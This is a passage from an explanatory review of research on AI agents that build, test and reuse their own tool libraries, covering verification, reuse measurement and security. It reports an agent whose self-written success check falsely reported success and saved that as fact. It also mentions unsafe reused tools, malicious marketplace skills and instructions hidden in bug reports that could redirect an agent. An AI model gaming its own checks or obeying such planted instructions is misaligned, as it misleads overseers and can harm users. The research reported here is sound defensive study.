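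### Which levels the agent should see

A library with several levels also gives the agent more tools to choose from. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 24 human-written tools for finding the cause of failures in large online services. The tools have three levels. The lowest fetches measurements such as memory use, the middle looks for unusual patterns in them, and the top suggests which part of the service caused the failure. The higher tools do all their own analysis, so the agent doesn't need to call the lower ones first.

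With only the top-level tools, Qwen3.7-Plus identified the faulty part in 82.8% of 375 cases. It scored slightly higher, 85.4%, without ready-made tools, writing its own analysis in Python, but that took more than twice as long. Adding lower-level tools sometimes made the agent worse at finding the faulty part, though it could help identify the type of failure. In some cases, the top-level tool gave the right answer, but the agent rejected it after looking at more data.

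The best set of tools also depended on the model. Adding the top level of tools to the two lower levels improved diagnosis for three of the four models that Luo and colleagues tested. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, became less accurate and rarely called the top-level tools.

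## Testing a new tool before keeping it

A mistake in a saved tool can affect every later task that uses it, so an agent should test a tool before adding it to the library. Simple checks catch crashes, but many faulty tools run without crashing and return the wrong answer. Catching those requires tests with known answers, and when a model writes the tests itself, they often contain the same mistakes as the tool.

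### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

Suppose the team wants `contributor_report` to show which company each person works for. `get_user` also returns an email address, so the agent takes the part after the @ sign. The function now ends like this:

```python
    report = []
    for uid, r in rows.items():
        user = get_user(uid)
        company = user["email"].split("@")[1]
        report.append({"name": user["name"], "company": company, **r})
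    return report
```

The function crashes when a contributor has no email address, because the field it tries to split is empty. The table shows which checks would find the problem.

| Check | What it can catch | Would it catch the missing email? |
|---|---|---|
| The code parses | A missing bracket | No |
| The code runs | A crash on one particular input | Only if that input includes such a person |
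| It solves the task it was made for | A wrong count for the billing project | No, because all twelve contributors have an email address |
| It passes held-out tests | Mistakes that show up on other projects | By luck |
| It handles malformed and boundary inputs | Missing fields, empty projects, impossible dates | Yes |

Running the code proves little, because Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it. If someone tests the function on a project with no commits, the loop never starts, and the function returns an empty list. The test would pass even if the code misspelled `get_user`.

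Held-out tests are much better, but they can miss rare cases. If 2% of users have no email address, a test project with twelve contributors has a 22% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹²). With five such projects and no shared contributors, the chance is 70%. A boundary test deliberately includes a contributor with no email address.

The agent probably can't create a user without an email address on the real site, but it can run the function with the given tools replaced by stand-ins that return whatever data the test needs. But a model that treats every user as having an email address will write a stand-in where they all do. It's safer to start from recorded responses and remove one field at a time.

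Each test also needs an expected answer. Here the function should list the person and leave the company blank:

```python
company = user["email"].split("@")[1] if user["email"] else None
```

The agent could also stop the crash by skipping any contributor who causes an error. The function would then run without crashing but leave that contributor out, so a test has to compare the output with the right answer.

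Most of the systems described so far, including Voyager and LATM, don't include boundary tests in their checks. SkillCraft's check for mostly empty output wouldn't catch one missing address.

### When light checks let bad tools through

*ToolSmith* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that had passed only light checks. Its agent answers questions about images using eight given tools, including web search and reverse image search. When the agent fails because it lacks a tool, a language model writes one. The new tools that helped were typically composites of a reverse image search and a fact lookup.

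The software scans each new tool for forbidden operations and runs it once on a dummy input. A model then reviews the code, but nothing compares the tool's output with a known answer. The table shows how often three models answered correctly on FVQA, a set of image questions that require outside facts.

| Who wrote the new tools | New tools accepted | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
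| Nobody (given tools only) | – | 55.0% | 62.7% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29% | 52.0% | 60.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 81% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 58.0% | 64.6% | 56.1% |

All three models did worse with tools made by the smallest model than with the given tools alone. The researchers read that model's code and found logic bugs in tools that had passed the checks. A higher acceptance rate also didn't reliably mean better tools. GPT-5 had fewer tools accepted than Qwen3-VL-32B because many of its tools duplicated existing ones, but GPT-5's tools helped more.

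The differences are only a few points, and Sun and colleagues treat this comparison as an illustration. They also looked at questions that the agent got wrong only after it received new tools. In some of these, the agent already had the right answer from an original tool but used a wrong answer from a new one.

### Tool-Genesis: working out what the tool should be

In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make a tool from a description of what people need. They collected 86 MCP servers with 508 tools, for purposes such as calendars, finance and data analysis. The model is given only the description and has to choose which tools the server should offer, write their schemas and then write the code.

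The researchers wrote 9,441 tests, many of them from recorded calls to the original servers. Each test gives a tool's name, its inputs and the expected output. To test invalid inputs, a language model writes inputs that each break one rule, for example by leaving out a required field, and specifies the error the tool should return. Three reviewers spent two weeks checking the servers, tasks and tests.

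Each model wrote everything both in a single attempt and in a repair loop, which gave it up to ten steps to run the code and fix it. The table shows how the scores changed from the single attempt to the repair loop, in percent. The strict tests add boundary and invalid inputs to the standard ones. For the last column, an agent based on Qwen3-14B used the new tools on realistic tasks, and a model compared its results with those from the original tools.

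| Model | Server launches | Interface matches the original | Standard tests | Strict tests | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9 → 94.1 | 68.8 → 86.7 | 28.1 → 42.1 | 16.1 → 24.6 | 37.2 → 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 → 97.7 | 11.6 → 91.2 | 8.4 → 44.8 | 3.7 → 25.5 | 10.3 → 58.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.2 → 96.4 | 1.2 → 82.1 | 0.7 → 34.2 | 0.0 → 18.0 | 1.2 → 47.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 → 69.4 | 1.1 → 64.6 | 0.1 → 24.3 | 0.1 → 12.1 | 1.2 → 33.2 |

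The repair loop was very good at getting servers to launch because a crash produces an error message that shows the model what to fix, but a wrong answer usually doesn't produce one. GPT-5.1 therefore launched a working server 94% of the time but scored only 25% on the strict tests, where none of the 14 models scored above 25.5%.

These scores are average credit per test, not the share of tests passed. Half the credit is for returning the expected fields, and half is for how similar the output's text is to the expected text. A tool that returns the right fields with the wrong numbers gets at least half credit. A tool can also lose credit for naming a field `company_name` when the original used `company`, even though the model had to guess the name. The 25% is a rough measure of correctness, and GPT-5.1's task score of 60.4 suggests that an agent could still get some use out of imperfect tools.

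Xia and colleagues left out servers that need a login or key for an outside service. The test therefore provides less evidence about tools like `contributor_report`, which depend on such services.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 500 successful tool-making traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 also improved its performance on other servers when it used the repair loop. The share of servers that launched rose from 69.4% to 77.7%, and the task score from 33.6 to 39.9. With a single attempt, only 4.7% launched even after fine-tuning.

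It's unclear whether the tools also became more correct. The strict test score reportedly rose from 45.6% to 53.3%, but the paper's main results list only 12.1% for the untrained model.

### EvolveTool-Bench: 215 of 222 tools scored zero

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) found an even larger gap between tools that run and tools that work correctly. Their test, EvolveTool-Bench, has sessions of eleven tasks, mostly about unfamiliar data formats and numerical problems. Some tasks need a function the agent doesn't have. Later tasks let it reuse or combine the functions it wrote, and some include edge cases.

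Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through eight sessions three times with each of three tool-making methods. The researchers kept all 222 tools it made and ran each on 10 to 22 inputs that the model had never seen, about half of them edge cases. Of these tools, 215 scored zero for correctness.

Hand-written tools passed the tests for all 16 abilities after the researchers fixed two tests that no tool could have passed. Claude Haiku 4.5's tools passed some of the tests too. Its tool for checking records against a set of rules got full marks in all three runs of one method.

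The agents' task results barely showed how bad the tools were. The agents completed 31% to 34% of the graded tasks in these sessions, compared with 34% for an agent that made no tools in an earlier run of the same test.

The zeros may be due to faulty logic in the tools, or the tools may do the right calculation but take inputs or return results in a different format from the one the tests expect. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy say the tools return wrong answers rather than crash, but they don't separate these two causes. But the average tool also crashed on about half of the edge cases.

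Examples from a second trial, with the larger Claude Sonnet, suggest that at least some of the zeros came from mismatches between the tools and their tests. One function that scored zero calculates a standard message signature, HMAC-SHA256, using code imported from Python itself. The test may have required the signature in a different format, or it may have covered a larger job of which the function did only one step. If such mismatches were common, fewer than 97% of the tools had faulty logic.

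A mismatched format is still a serious problem for composite tools, because their code relies on exact fields and types.

The Sonnet trial also included a session in which task success was misleading. The agent completed 95% of the tasks, but a function it wrote to decode a binary format scored zero on the held-out tests. The function had passed half of the tests the agent wrote for it. Even the published examples that the researchers call correct got only half of the held-out answers right. The researchers don't report what share of Sonnet's tools scored zero.

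The main result comes from one small model released in 2025, and the researchers had to adapt existing methods to their test. ToolMaker, for example, normally starts from an existing code repository and checks its work against reference tests, but here it had neither. The 97% figure is therefore a reason for caution about small models that make tools without independent tests, but it doesn't measure how good the original methods or today's leading models are.

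### Tests that repeat the tool's mistakes

If there are no known answers, a model can write the tests itself, but these can be unreliable too. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs that check whether an agent has completed a task. They then ran these programs on nearly 5,000 hidden solutions, some correct and some not.

GPT-6 Astra did best overall. Its checkers rejected 94.6% of the incorrect solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the correct ones. Every model was better at rejecting incorrect solutions than at accepting correct ones. An agent that relied on such checkers would discard many good tools.

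In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed in detail, about nine in ten of these false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task. One checker identified office products using a list of keywords that left out headphones, so it rejected all nine correct solutions.

The agents could test their checkers before submitting them, but this often didn't help. Some tried only solutions that fit their own assumptions. Others submitted a checker without ever seeing it accept a correct solution.

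`contributor_report` has an assumption of this kind. It counts the bug reports of people who have also made commits but leaves out anyone who has only reported bugs. If the team considers those people contributors, the report is wrong. A model that made this mistake when it wrote the function will probably repeat it in the tests, so the function will pass them.

It can help to have a fresh session of a language model write the tests, as in *OpenSkill* (2026). The session has access to the files that a new skill produced, but not to the skill's code or the reasoning behind it. It recalculates the expected values from the original inputs or gets them from outside sources. Outside sources are important because the fresh session might still misread the request in the same way as the session that wrote the skill.

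The tests themselves also need checking. They should accept at least one answer that someone has checked by hand, which would expose a checker that rejects everything. They should also fail when the tool is broken, which someone can check by deleting the line in `contributor_report` that counts issues and seeing whether any test fails. Programmers call this mutation testing. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such changes to their reference checkers, and their hidden test cases detected all of them.

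### How reuse spreads unsafe code

A tool can give the right answers and still be unsafe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, each designed around a known type of security flaw. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive into a folder and may save a tool for doing so. It must then unpack another archive, which might contain a file named `../etc/passwd`. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so a tool that doesn't check file paths could write outside the chosen folder and overwrite a system file.

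A model judged whether the agent acted unsafely on the second task. The rate of behavior judged unsafe ranged from 56% to 76% across eight models and averaged 65.5%. In 24% to 48% of cases, the saved tool had a flaw. In another 20% to 40%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary safety checks.

A tool that is harmless in one context can also be harmful in another. In one example, an agent wrote a tool to find personal information in customer data from a fixed list of categories, such as names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

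These rates don't apply to everyday work, because the researchers designed the tasks to bring out security flaws. People also sometimes overstate the results. For example, the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made and reused vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases, but the detailed results show 76% for GPT-4o and 56% and 60% for the two Gemini 2.5 models.

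According to the survey, an unsafe tool stays in an agent's library and affects every task that reuses it, whereas a security breach in an agent without a library usually ends with the session. Systems that keep any tool that adds new abilities also tend to keep risky ones.

Agents are even worse at spotting malicious code written by others. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of popular GitHub projects and had agents turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7% of the time, rising to 69% when the prompt told it to assess safety first. Jiang and colleagues describe a real campaign that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets through nearly 1,200 malicious skills on an agent marketplace.

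To make self-made tools safer, Shao and colleagues proposed scanning each new tool for flaws and having a model check it again before reuse, but they didn't test this. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar audit in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*. Their system writes tools that detect dangerous actions by agents, but on average over 20% of these tools had security flaws themselves.

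A separate agent then audited and repaired the tools. The share of risky programming tools fell from 44.8% to 8.2% with DeepSeek, and the share of risky finance tools fell from 15.9% to 1.9% with GPT-4o. A language model identified the flaws before and after the audit, so it may have missed some that an attacker would find.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a system that keeps checking skills after they enter the library. It audits each new skill and tries to repair risky ones without breaking the useful parts. If the repair fails, it puts the skill in a reversible quarantine. It also records any harmful outcomes when an agent uses a skill. As these add up, it first makes the skill less likely to appear in searches, then quarantines it, and finally retires it.

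### What a sandbox can and can't prevent

Most of these systems run new code in a sandbox, which limits the damage it can do. For example, the sandbox in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) stops code from creating files, starting other programs or opening network connections. The researchers tested their setup by trying to read the hidden answers, escape from the sandbox and fake a success message, and ran their experiment only after every attempt had failed.

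A sandbox like this works well for `median_gap`, which only does arithmetic. But `contributor_report` needs data from the code-hosting site, so the harness has to run its calls outside the sandbox with the agent's access rights. If a composite tool is allowed to send email, the sandbox won't stop it from emailing the wrong person.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving tools only the permissions that the current task needs. `contributor_report` needs to read commits, issues and user profiles on certain projects, but it doesn't need to change anything.

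A tool with limited permissions can still leak data. If `contributor_report` returned full email addresses, the agent might later post them publicly. Tools can also pass on instructions hidden in the data they read. For example, a stranger could file a bug report containing an instruction to send them a password, and the agent might follow it. `contributor_report` is fairly safe from this because it only counts bug reports, but a tool that returned their text would need more care.

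### A procedure for accepting a tool

None of these studies tests a complete procedure, but together they support the following steps:

1. Decide what the tool should return before anyone writes the tests, including when data is missing. For `contributor_report`, the team should decide whether people who only report bugs count as contributors.
2. Parse the code, scan it for dangerous operations and run it in a sandbox. Use stand-ins for any given tools that send, buy or delete something.
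3. Repeat the original task with the new tool and compare the result with the trace.
4. Have a separate session write held-out tests without seeing the code. Make sure the tests accept an answer that someone has checked and reject a deliberately broken version of the tool.
5. Remove or corrupt one piece of input at a time, and check the output as well as looking for crashes.
6. Have another model look for security flaws, and repeat this before using the tool on a new kind of data.
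7. Give the tool only the permissions it needs, keep a record of its failures and withdraw it if they become frequent.

An agent that relies only on random tests needs many of them to find rare problems. For a 95% chance of catching a mistake, it needs 29 tests if the mistake affects one input in ten, and 149 if it affects one in fifty. A single well-chosen test can find the missing email address.

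The amount of testing should also depend on what the tool does. If `contributor_report` makes a mistake, someone can correct the report. If a tool sends emails or makes payments, withdrawing it won't undo what it has already done, so a person should approve the tool first.

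## Checking whether saved tools are reused

An agent that saves tools may score higher without reusing them. Making a tool can improve an answer even if the tool is never used again, as in CREATOR, which normally used each function only once. Systems that build libraries also tend to call the model more often, and extra attempts alone can raise a score a lot.

Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 5% of its attempts, and software can recognize a correct proof. With 10 attempts per problem, the model will solve about 40% of such problems (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 60 attempts, it will solve about 95%. A system that writes and stores proofs, and uses six times as much computing as the model with 10 attempts, should have to beat 95% rather than 40%.

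A model's score can also be a poor measure of its library's quality. A weak model may score badly with excellent functions because it calls them with the wrong inputs, while a strong model can score well with a useless library by ignoring it and solving the problem from scratch.

### How to measure reuse

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, and Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, used three measurements that work for almost any system with a library:

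- **Count direct reuse in correct answers.** The first correct answer that contains a saved tool is a use, and each later one is a reuse. If `contributor_report` appears in correct answers about three projects, the agent has reused it twice.
- **Remove only the sharing between tasks.** The system still writes and improves tools, but each task starts with its own empty library. Removing the tool-writing step as well would mix two effects.
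- **Match the computing cost.** The version without a library gets the same budget, which usually means more attempts.

A model can also copy part of an old tool and edit it, which a count of exact matches would miss. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues call this soft reuse. They measured how much of an old piece of text has to change before it appears in the new answer:

distance = (words to delete or replace) / (words in the old text)

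Adding words doesn't increase the distance, because the old text is normally a small part of the answer. If 10 of the old text's 40 words have to change, the distance is 0.25. A distance of 0 means that all the old text's words appear in the answer in the same order.

Two answers to similar problems can look alike by coincidence. So the researchers also measured how similar the model's answers were to text that the same system had written for the same problems but the model hadn't seen in its prompt.

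### LEGO-Prover: over 20,000 lemmas, one reuse

LEGO-Prover turns math proofs written in English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. Its library contains lemmas, which are small proved statements that larger proofs can use, much as programs use saved functions. The system's prover requests lemmas that might help and writes the full proof with some saved lemmas in its prompt. Its evolver proves the requested lemmas and rewrites old ones to make them more useful.

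LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas. Its developers released logs of the final attempts on the problems it solved, and the prompts in those logs contained 1,233 lemmas. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found one lemma that appeared word for word in two solutions, and none that appeared in three. Even when they counted any lemma whose name came up again, they found only six.

These logs don't cover the evolver, which might have used old lemmas to write new ones. So the researchers reran the system on 12 problems with GPT-4o-mini, giving each problem its own library. This version solved only one problem fewer than the normal one.

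The 2025 study repeated the count with three newer models. GPT-4o-mini copied a lemma from its prompt into 13 of 189 successful proofs, so it could use lemmas. But none of the 583 lemmas it saw in those attempts appeared word for word in two proofs. The researchers didn't find soft reuse either. The lemmas in a prompt resembled the resulting proof more than unseen lemmas did, but they were no more likely to resemble two different proofs. Most of the lemmas were probably too specific to help with a second problem.

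The researchers then compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that has no library. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all test problems | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% of the problems | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, 10% of the problems | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

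With the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover did better with two of the three models. But each of its attempts cost about six times as much, or 14 times with o3-mini, partly because the evolver runs alongside the prover. At equal cost, LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o got nine attempts per problem instead of 50, and the advantage disappeared.

A library might need many attempts before it contains enough to be useful. To check this, the researchers also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts, up to about the full cost of the LEGO-Prover runs where they could afford it. Draft-Sketch-Prove did about as well as LEGO-Prover or better throughout. The samples for GPT-4o and o3-mini were small, but no model showed a clear benefit from the library.

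### TroVE: three reuses in 3,201 questions

In the 2024 study, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also reran TroVE on 3,201 competition questions from MATH. TroVE saved only 15 functions, and none in four of the seven subjects. It reused a test for perfect squares in one correct solution and a test for prime numbers in two, though standard Python packages already offer both tests.

The count leaves out saved lines such as `import math`, because the model would probably have written those anyway.

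The researchers then switched off the mode in which TroVE uses its library and divided its five attempts per question between the other two modes. This removed reuse but kept the total at 15 attempts and the amount of computing roughly the same. TroVE did better without reuse in three of the four subjects tested, and the difference was statistically significant in two. In number theory, for example, its score rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. It did slightly worse in geometry, where its library contained only import statements.

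Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that these results may reflect the problems more than the methods. After looking through MATH, they suspected that its questions were too varied and that standard packages already covered what the questions had in common. An agent can't reuse a function that no later question needs. The researchers suggest building a test from a known library, so that it is clear which functions an agent could have reused.

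SkillCraft's tasks, by contrast, are repetitive, so an agent has many chances to run the same skill again. Ordinary work probably falls between SkillCraft and MATH, so a team would have to count reuse on its own tasks.

### What newer agents reuse

*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that operates a computer by typing commands and can save programs as it works. On 105 long desktop tasks from OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol saved 776 programs and ran 192 of them (24.7%) more than once. To find medical records among many image files in one task, the agent wrote a program that combined the images into a single picture and read them all at once.

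This rate is much higher than TroVE's, but it counts repeated runs within the same task, so it doesn't show that a program was useful later. A program that crashed and ran again after a repair could also count as reused.

The agent's score fell from 67.9 to 55.5 when the researchers told it not to read or change files with commands. The drop doesn't measure the value of saved tools alone, because the agent also lost the ability to edit documents directly and keep notes.

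Research on robots provides better evidence about reuse across tasks. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write Python programs to control robot arms in 330 simulated tasks. After each task, an agent could save code and written notes for the next one.

Claude Opus 5 reused its code often. On the first half of RoboLab, the hardest set of tasks, its programs imported 202 different skills 660 times over three runs. One skill, for gripping a wide bowl by its rim, appeared in 66 later programs. By the end, each run's library held over 300 skills, but a typical final program imported only five.

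The skills that carried over to a new simulator were general routines for gripping and moving, not solutions to particular tasks. Weaker models reused saved skills less. DeepSeek-v4-flash imported saved code in only 20% of its RoboLab programs, and Gemini 3.6 Flash called most of its skills only once.

SEAR also tests whether a library helps more than extra attempts would. Each model gets the same total time per task, either in one long session or in three short ones, with only the best of the three counted. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on RoboLab.

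| Model | Best of three short sessions | One long session | One long session with a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.5 | 46.9 | 42.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.4 | 30.1 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.1 | 18.3 | 20.3 |

Gemini's apparent gain from the library disappears when the library is compared with three short sessions. Kimi gains a great deal from it. Across five models and five sets of tasks, the library added an average of 12 points where a model succeeded 30% to 80% of the time without it, 3 points where the success rate was lower, and 0.9 points where it was higher. A model has little worth saving if it nearly always fails, and little room to improve if it nearly always succeeds.

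Some successes with a library are due to luck. Wang and colleagues looked at tasks that a model had failed completely in two runs without a library. It then succeeded at least once on 22.5% of them in a third run without a library, and on 32.5% with a library. The difference of 10 percentage points is a fairer estimate of the library's effect than 32.5%. One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers matched time rather than the amount of computation.

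### Testing a library by giving it to other agents

A tool may go unused because its interface is bad. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, studied this with a test called LibraryDesignBench. It covers 15 kinds of software library in four programming languages, and has two phases:

1. **Design.** An agent reads what the library should be able to do, along with two or three example problems. It has four hours to write the library and chooses the functions, names and inputs itself.
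2. **Use.** Three cheaper models write programs with the library. There are 242 problems in total, and it's possible to solve all of them without a library.

One task, for example, is to write a library for building command-line programs in the language Rust. Programmers normally build such programs with a library called clap.

Each program's score is

score = *q*² × *s*

where *q* is the share of tests it passes and *s* is its simplicity. To find *s*, the researchers compare the program with an expert's solution that uses the human-written library. They use four measures: the number of lines, two counts of branching, and a measure of how many symbols the code contains and how varied they are. For each measure they calculate

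min(expert's value / program's value, 1)

and *s* is the average of the four results. A program that passes every test but is 1.5 times as large on every measure scores 0.67. One that matches the expert's size but passes 80% of the tests scores 0.64, because squaring *q* makes mistakes expensive.

The table shows some of the results, with scores and simplicity multiplied by 100. The cost is for solving one problem and doesn't include writing the library.

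| Who wrote the library | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 | 17.4¢ |
| People | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 | 24.0¢ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 85.7% | 58.7 | 15.5¢ |
| GPT-6 Sol | 38.5 | 85.2% | 51.6 | 15.0¢ |
| Nobody (no library) | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 | 9.8¢ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 | 17.5¢ |

The libraries hardly affected how many tests the programs passed. Good libraries made the programs shorter, but solving a problem with a library cost more than solving it without one.

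Claude Opus 5.5's libraries scored slightly higher than the human-written ones, but this doesn't show that it invented better designs. In 11 of the 15 tasks, the agents' libraries reproduced the main ideas of the human-written library, which the models probably knew from training.

A bad library can also be worse than none. DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries lowered the average score. In Haskell, about 70% of designer-task combinations scored lower than the version without a library.

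LibraryDesignBench measures how much code a library saves, not how often an agent chooses to use it. It instructs models to rely on the library as much as possible, but an agent with a library of its own skills may not try as hard to use it.

### Why agents rewrite what a library already does

Even with the human-written libraries, the models' programs were much longer than the experts' solutions. To find out why, Orlanski and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna examine 810 programs written with agents' libraries, all of which failed at least one test and were longer than the expert's. For each program, Luna picked the main cause of the extra code and the main cause of the failed tests.

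| Main cause | Extra code | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| A function almost fits but can't be adapted | 35% | 17% |
| The interface takes too much code to use | 29% | 8% |
| The function doesn't exist | 14% | 16% |
| The function has a bug or is too slow | 3% | 16% |
| The model overlooked or misunderstood something that would have worked | 18% | 43% |

Rigid or wordy interfaces therefore caused 64% of the cases of extra code, compared with 14% for missing functions.

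`contributor_report` is rigid in this sense because no input makes it include people who have only reported bugs. An agent that needs them has to write its own function. An optional input such as `include_reporters=True` would fix this. The function could also be wordy to use, since an agent comparing five projects has to call it five times and write code to combine the results.

However, tests failed most often because the model didn't find or didn't understand something in the library that the program needed. In just over half of these cases, the model found the function but missed a fact about it, such as a default setting.

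These percentages are rough. One model judged each program once, and nobody checked its labels by hand. The judge also belongs to the same family as one of the models that wrote the programs. For each failure, the procedure looks for a change to the library that would have prevented it, even when the model that wrote the program made a logical mistake. This probably overstates the share of failures caused by the library.

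The way agents search adds to the problem. When given only a brief instruction to use the human-written library, GPT-5.6 Luna did not open it in 24% of its attempts. When it did search, it mostly looked for function names it expected to find, and few of its search terms shared a word with the task.

In one problem, the program had to match different forms of the same word. With little reasoning, Luna searched for "Stemmer", looked at only the first 100 lines of results and concluded that the library couldn't do this. It scored 0. In all six attempts with more reasoning, it used the library's built-in function and scored between 79 and 96.

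An agent may remember the functions in the clap library from training, but the tools it saved itself, such as `contributor_report`, weren't in its training data, so it depends on their names and descriptions.

### How a large library hides the right tool

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents perform when they have to find a skill in a large collection. The researchers gathered 34,198 skills from public projects, all in the `SKILL.md` format, so most rely at least partly on written instructions. They tested three models on 84 tasks that come with skills written specifically for those tasks.

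These skills are unusually helpful. For example, one task is to find the days on which certain rivers flooded, and the skills for it explain which data service to use, where to find the flood levels and how to count the days.

The researchers then made the test harder step by step. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| How the agent gets skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
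|---|---|---|---|
| It must read all the right skills | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| It has the right skills and decides which to read | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| It searches the collection, including the right skills | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| It searches the collection without the right skills | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| It has no skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Claude lost about 70% of its gain from skills between the second row and the third. Even a few irrelevant skills lowered its performance. When the researchers gave it the right skills mixed with distracting ones, usually five in total, it completed 43.5% of the tasks. It read every right skill in 31% of attempts, down from 49%.

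The two other models did slightly worse with unsuitable skills than with none, probably because they spent effort on instructions that didn't apply. Kimi read skills more often than Claude did but completed fewer tasks, so finding a skill isn't enough to complete a task.

### How saved mistakes misdirect an agent

A library can also contain the wrong tools. In SEAR, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on RoboLab with its own library than without one. The library had mostly methods for locating objects and few checks on whether the robot had gripped anything. In the failures that Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent reused settings from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they had failed.

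The researchers then gave GPT-5.6 Sol other models' libraries. Its score rose from 46.9% without a library to 55.7% with Kimi K3's and 60.6% with Claude Opus 5's. So GPT-5.6 Sol could use a library well, and the main problem was what its own library contained.

One saved mistake did more damage than all of this. In some runs, agents practiced without an outside judge and had to write their own test of success. Claude Opus 5 based one such test on 16 attempts, and the object happened not to move in any of the three that failed. The test later reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent stopped trying whenever the test reported success, and it saved the false result as a fact for later sessions. This run scored 4.6%, while two other runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

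A growing library can help if the agent keeps improving skills that many tasks share. Wang and colleagues froze one Opus program at four points as its library grew, then tested each version on the same 44 tasks. Success rose from 15.5% to 31.6%, mainly because the gripping routines had improved, though this was a single run.

### What the remedies have achieved

**Clearer interfaces.** Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra extra guidance for designing libraries. The model first wrote short programs that other agents should be able to write, then built the functions those programs needed. It included the programs as examples and, where possible, had new agents try the library so it could fix whatever they had trouble with. For command-line programs, this replaced long chains of setup code with single calls.

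The average score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, and the cost of writing a library rose from $4.51 to $8.24. The researchers tested the guidance with only one model and only as a whole, so it isn't clear which part helped.

The user's instructions mattered more. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna in detail to read the documentation, search for each function it needed and check for duplicated code raised its score from 37.0 to 45.5.

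Liu and colleagues compared ways of searching their collection of skills. A single search based on the task's description put 47.0% of the right skills in the top five results. This rose to 65.5% when Claude could search repeatedly, search by both keywords and meaning, and inspect the candidates. With keywords alone, Claude found only 26.6%.

The agent also attempted the task, reflected on which skills had helped and rewrote them for a fresh attempt. Claude's success rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the right skills, but didn't improve without them (38.4% before and 37.9% after). Kimi's fell from 33.5% to 26.7% even when the right skills were included. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test with no skills written for it, Claude scored 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with the skills it found and 65.5% after rewriting them. Some of that last gain may come from the extra practice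 attempt rather than from the skills.

Merging similar tools can also make the right one easier to find, as *ToolLibGen* showed.

**Checks before saving.** *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system in which a second agent tests each new skill. In one task, the robot saw a radio on a table but couldn't reach it because it kept choosing positions too close to the table's edge. The first agent fixed this by trying other angles of approach, and recorded that advice along with the type of error it solves. Before a skill enters the library, a fresh agent attempts the original task with it, and the system keeps the skill only if that agent also succeeds.

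With a library from earlier tasks, ASPIRE completed 31% of a set of longer, unfamiliar tasks, compared with 4% for earlier coding agents. But those agents differed from ASPIRE in more than their libraries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the library's effect. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that on another test, the library and a better debugging system together raised success from 14% to 62%, which doesn't separate their effects either. Wang and colleagues note that ASPIRE's developers compared it with a version that had an empty library, but not with repeated attempts on the same budget.

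There is less evidence that deleting tools helps. SCAFFOLD deletes skills that often fail, while TrackRL randomly withholds skills and deletes those whose absence makes no difference. Both systems did well, but their overall scores don't show how much the deletions contributed.

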